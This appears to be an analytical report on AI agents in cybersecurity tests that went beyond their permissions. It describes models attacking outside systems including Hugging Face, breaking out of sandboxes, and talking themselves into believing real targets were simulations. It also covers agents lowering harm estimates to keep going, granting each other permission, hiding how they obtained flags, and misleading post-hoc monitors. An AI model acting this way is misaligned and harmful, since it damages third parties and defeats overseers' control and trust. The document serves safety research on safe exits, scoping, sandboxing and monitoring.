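Mythos 5 made this mistake even though it was able to read the evidence. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the run, without the rest of the history, the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 clearly described the evidence as real after only 1% of its actions.

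Some of this gap arises because Anthropic asked the copies about reality, while the original model could ignore the question, which it did 27% of the time. In 72% of cases it attributed the output to a simulation, so it misread the evidence more often than it overlooked it.

Mythos 5 also revised its estimate in the direction that favored continuing. During the run, Anthropic asked for the probability that the target was real, and Mythos 5 answered 5%. When Anthropic asked why it was proceeding if there was a 5% chance of harming someone, the model lowered its estimate to between 1% and 2%, or less, and carried on.

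Even the lower estimate would usually be a reason to stop. Suppose that finishing the task is worth 40 points and that damage to a real company is a loss of 10,000, as in the example with the live database. At a 5% chance that the target is real, the expected damage is 500 points. At 1% it is still 100, which is more than the task is worth. Even if the action were certain to finish the task, it would be worthwhile only if the chance were below 0.4%.

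Wrong probabilities alone therefore don't explain what Mythos 5 did. It would also have had to give the possible damage much less weight than in this example, or fail to connect its estimate with its decision. Across all cases where it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time.

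The internal research model examined the question more carefully but also reached the wrong answer. It used about 50,000 tokens to test whether the internet was real and concluded that it was working in a sealed copy. A separate instance of the model judged 66% of the same evidence to be signs of a real system, compared with 31% in the original run. When Anthropic replayed this period, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time. Exploring more helps little if the agent interprets the results to suit its plan.

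### Did training reward probing?

OpenAI found cases in which it had accidentally rewarded agents for exploring where they shouldn't. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a specified time, but the website had no way to set one. The agent gained control of the computer it was using, changed the time and received a reward. This kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

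That trend fits the explanation but can't prove it, because other things also changed as the model trained. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks that the model could cheat on. In simulated tests, the trained model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model didn't misbehave as much before this training.

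The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can make a model more willing to take harmful actions in pursuit of a task. It doesn't show how much this contributed to the real incidents, because Anthropic deliberately filled the experiment's training with faulty tasks. Anthropic's ordinary training also contained some faulty tasks. In a spring 2026 review, the company flagged over 10% of its training environments for problems such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat.

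Biased reasoning is harder to trace to the same source. Anthropic found examples of it in training, but they didn't become more common as training went on, and the company couldn't identify a single cause. More training on good behaviour reduced the problem.

Newer models have improved, but they still can't be relied on to stay within their permission. Anthropic built a simulated task that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing that their environment was a simulation, which was true, so their rate on real systems may be different.

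### Did they lack a safe exit?

A safe exit is an accepted way for an agent to stop, report that a task seems impossible, or ask for help. The early version of Opus 4.6 lacked one. After making its target unreachable, it tried to end the run with a command that didn't work because of a fault in the test software. It tried to give up seven more times, and between those attempts it began breaking into outside systems.

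Anthropic replayed its internal research model's run with an added instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if it gave a valid reason why the environment had failed. In replays that started when the model discovered that its target was gone, it always ended the task within four turns. In replays that started later, when it was debating whether the internet was real, it ended the task within ten turns only 40% of the time.

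An exit therefore seems to work best at the moment the permitted route fails. Once the agent has started looking for another route, it is less likely to stop, even when it has more turns to do so.

The agents at OpenAI also had no good way to ask for help. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did so. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it.

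Several agents asked each other for permission. One recognised that it shouldn't run code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another then set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead, which the first treated as authorisation. Asking peers did prevent some harm. When one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner under questionable circumstances, another objected and the first dropped the idea. But the agents giving approval had no authority over Hugging Face's systems, and most of them wanted the same information as the agent asking.

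The lack of an exit can't explain every case. Faulty instructions led some of AISI's agents to believe they couldn't solve the task within its limits, but others took unsanctioned actions even when they had the information they needed. Some agents at OpenAI also kept going after they had a flag they could submit.

The evidence fits a combination of causes. Impossible tasks gave agents a reason to look further, and training had taught some of them that unauthorised routes could be rewarded. When agents found such a route, they gave too little weight to harm or permission. Biased reasoning then helped some of them continue.

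### How far do these cases generalise?

To measure what the models could do, all three organisations had switched off safeguards that normally block dangerous cybersecurity work. The tasks also asked the models to attack computers, which is very different from a developer asking an agent to fix a crash. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

How often agents exceeded their permission depended heavily on the setting. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, examined 9.2 million more closely for signs of internet access, and found no further incidents as serious as the four it already knew about. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 8% of the runs in one difficult test with open internet access.

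METR's sample can't show how often agents in general behave this way either. OpenAI selected the transcripts because those agents had used the message board or shown other signs of involvement, so agents that reached an impossible task and quietly gave up would mostly be missing. METR also had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the attacking agents. METR found no sign that the model had lied about the transcripts, but wasn't confident it would have noticed.

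It remains unclear what the models believed. Their written reasoning is useful evidence, but it may leave out part of what influenced them. When Anthropic told Mythos 5 that its answers would be private, the share that admitted possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. Anthropic's tools for examining a model's internal activity gave weak signs that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't express, but these tools can produce false explanations. AISI's evidence is also mixed on when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

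### Rewarding agents for stopping

OpenAI plans to reward models in training for recognising broken tasks, asking for clarification and stopping safely. Suppose instead a grader gives an agent 100 points for a solution and nothing for failing or stopping. If the task is impossible and a forbidden shortcut has a 1% chance of fooling the grader, the shortcut earns 1 point on average, so an agent that maximises only its reward will try it.

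If an honest report that the task is impossible earns 20 points and a successful shortcut earns 100, the shortcut needs a better than 20% chance of working to have the higher expected score. This removes the incentive to try unlikely shortcuts, but one with a 90% chance of working is still worth 90 points on average, so the grader also has to detect and penalise shortcuts.

Rewarding every decision to stop would create another problem, because an agent with a 10% chance of solving a task would score higher by giving up. To avoid this, the grader should reward a report of impossibility only when it is correct or well supported. Anthropic's exit test included a similar safeguard by requiring the model to justify its decision.

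### Checking that tasks are solvable

Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that each task has a solution before they run it, and AISI is adding similar checks. These checks would remove one of the main reasons agents look beyond the permitted route.

A test of new abilities needs some tasks that no model has solved, so removing all unsolved tasks isn't a good way to get rid of the impossible ones. A correct answer also doesn't prove that the intended solution works. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness, yet OpenAI's models had produced correct answers to 78% of the tasks. Either the estimate is too high or some of those answers came from an unintended route.

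A task can also become impossible after it starts. The internal research model's target shut down on schedule, and the early Opus 4.6 broke its own target. Advance checks would have missed both problems, so agents need a working way to quit even on tasks that start out solvable.

### Stating the scope

Anthropic recommends specifying which systems an agent may use and phrasing limits as commands, such as "You should not access the internet", which remains clear if the agent finds a connection. If the agent was instead told "You do not have internet access", finding a connection makes that statement false, and the agent may take this as evidence that it is in a simulation.

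A reminder of an agent's limits can become less effective within a few turns. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to stay within the systems named in its task, the model stopped immediately in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55% if one turn came in between, and 40% if three did. Without a reminder, it never stopped. An instruction at the start of a run that lasts many hours may therefore provide little protection, and software that repeats the limit before each risky action might work better.

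The agents at OpenAI had clear instructions about how to get the flag, but many worked hard to hide that they had got it another way. Scope statements are most useful for a model such as Opus 4.7, which misunderstood its permission but stopped when someone corrected it.

### Limiting access and watching agents as they work

Restricting an agent's access doesn't depend on the agent's judgment. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. OpenAI did block direct internet access, but its agents got out through the shared software server. A sandbox therefore has to restrict the services an agent can reach as well as the agent's own internet connection. The barriers should be independent so that one fault doesn't disable them all.

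Live monitoring can limit the damage when a barrier fails. OpenAI says its current monitors, which check agents' reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This claim may be optimistic, because OpenAI now knows what the attack looked like. The alert on 27 June shows that detection doesn't help if nobody stops the run. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive one of the most serious alerts should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

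Monitors that rely on an agent's explanation can repeat its mistakes. Anthropic tested a monitor that reviews reasoning after a run, and it missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model argued persuasively that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught this kind of behaviour in tests. AISI discovered its incident through unusual network traffic, a signal that doesn't depend on what an agent writes. But the actions had begun three days earlier, so AISI is adding monitors that can intervene during a run.

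### What changed under OpenAI's production set-up

The largest reported improvement comes from a comparison OpenAI made after the incident. OpenAI measured how often models working on ExploitGym compromised computer systems outside their task. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when models ran with the software and standing instructions OpenAI uses for customers instead of the simpler instructions it uses for research tests.

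OpenAI changed the software and the instructions together, so we can't tell from the comparison which one made the difference. The software may affect which tools a model has and how it uses them, while the instructions tell it to stay within bounds and avoid harm. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and describes the software as ChatGPT's in one place and as belonging to its coding agent, Codex, in another. To separate the effects, OpenAI would have to test each change alone, with the same model, tasks and amount of reasoning.

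Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board. That could be because they became more willing to take risks, or because they had more time to find the board. A result from short runs might not hold for agents that work for several days.

The risk also grows with the number of agents, even after a 100-fold reduction. If the rate fell from 1% to 0.01%, a company running 20,000 agents would expect two of them to compromise an outside system, down from 200. This is the unilateralist's curse again, and a message board makes it worse because hundreds of other agents can copy what the first one finds.
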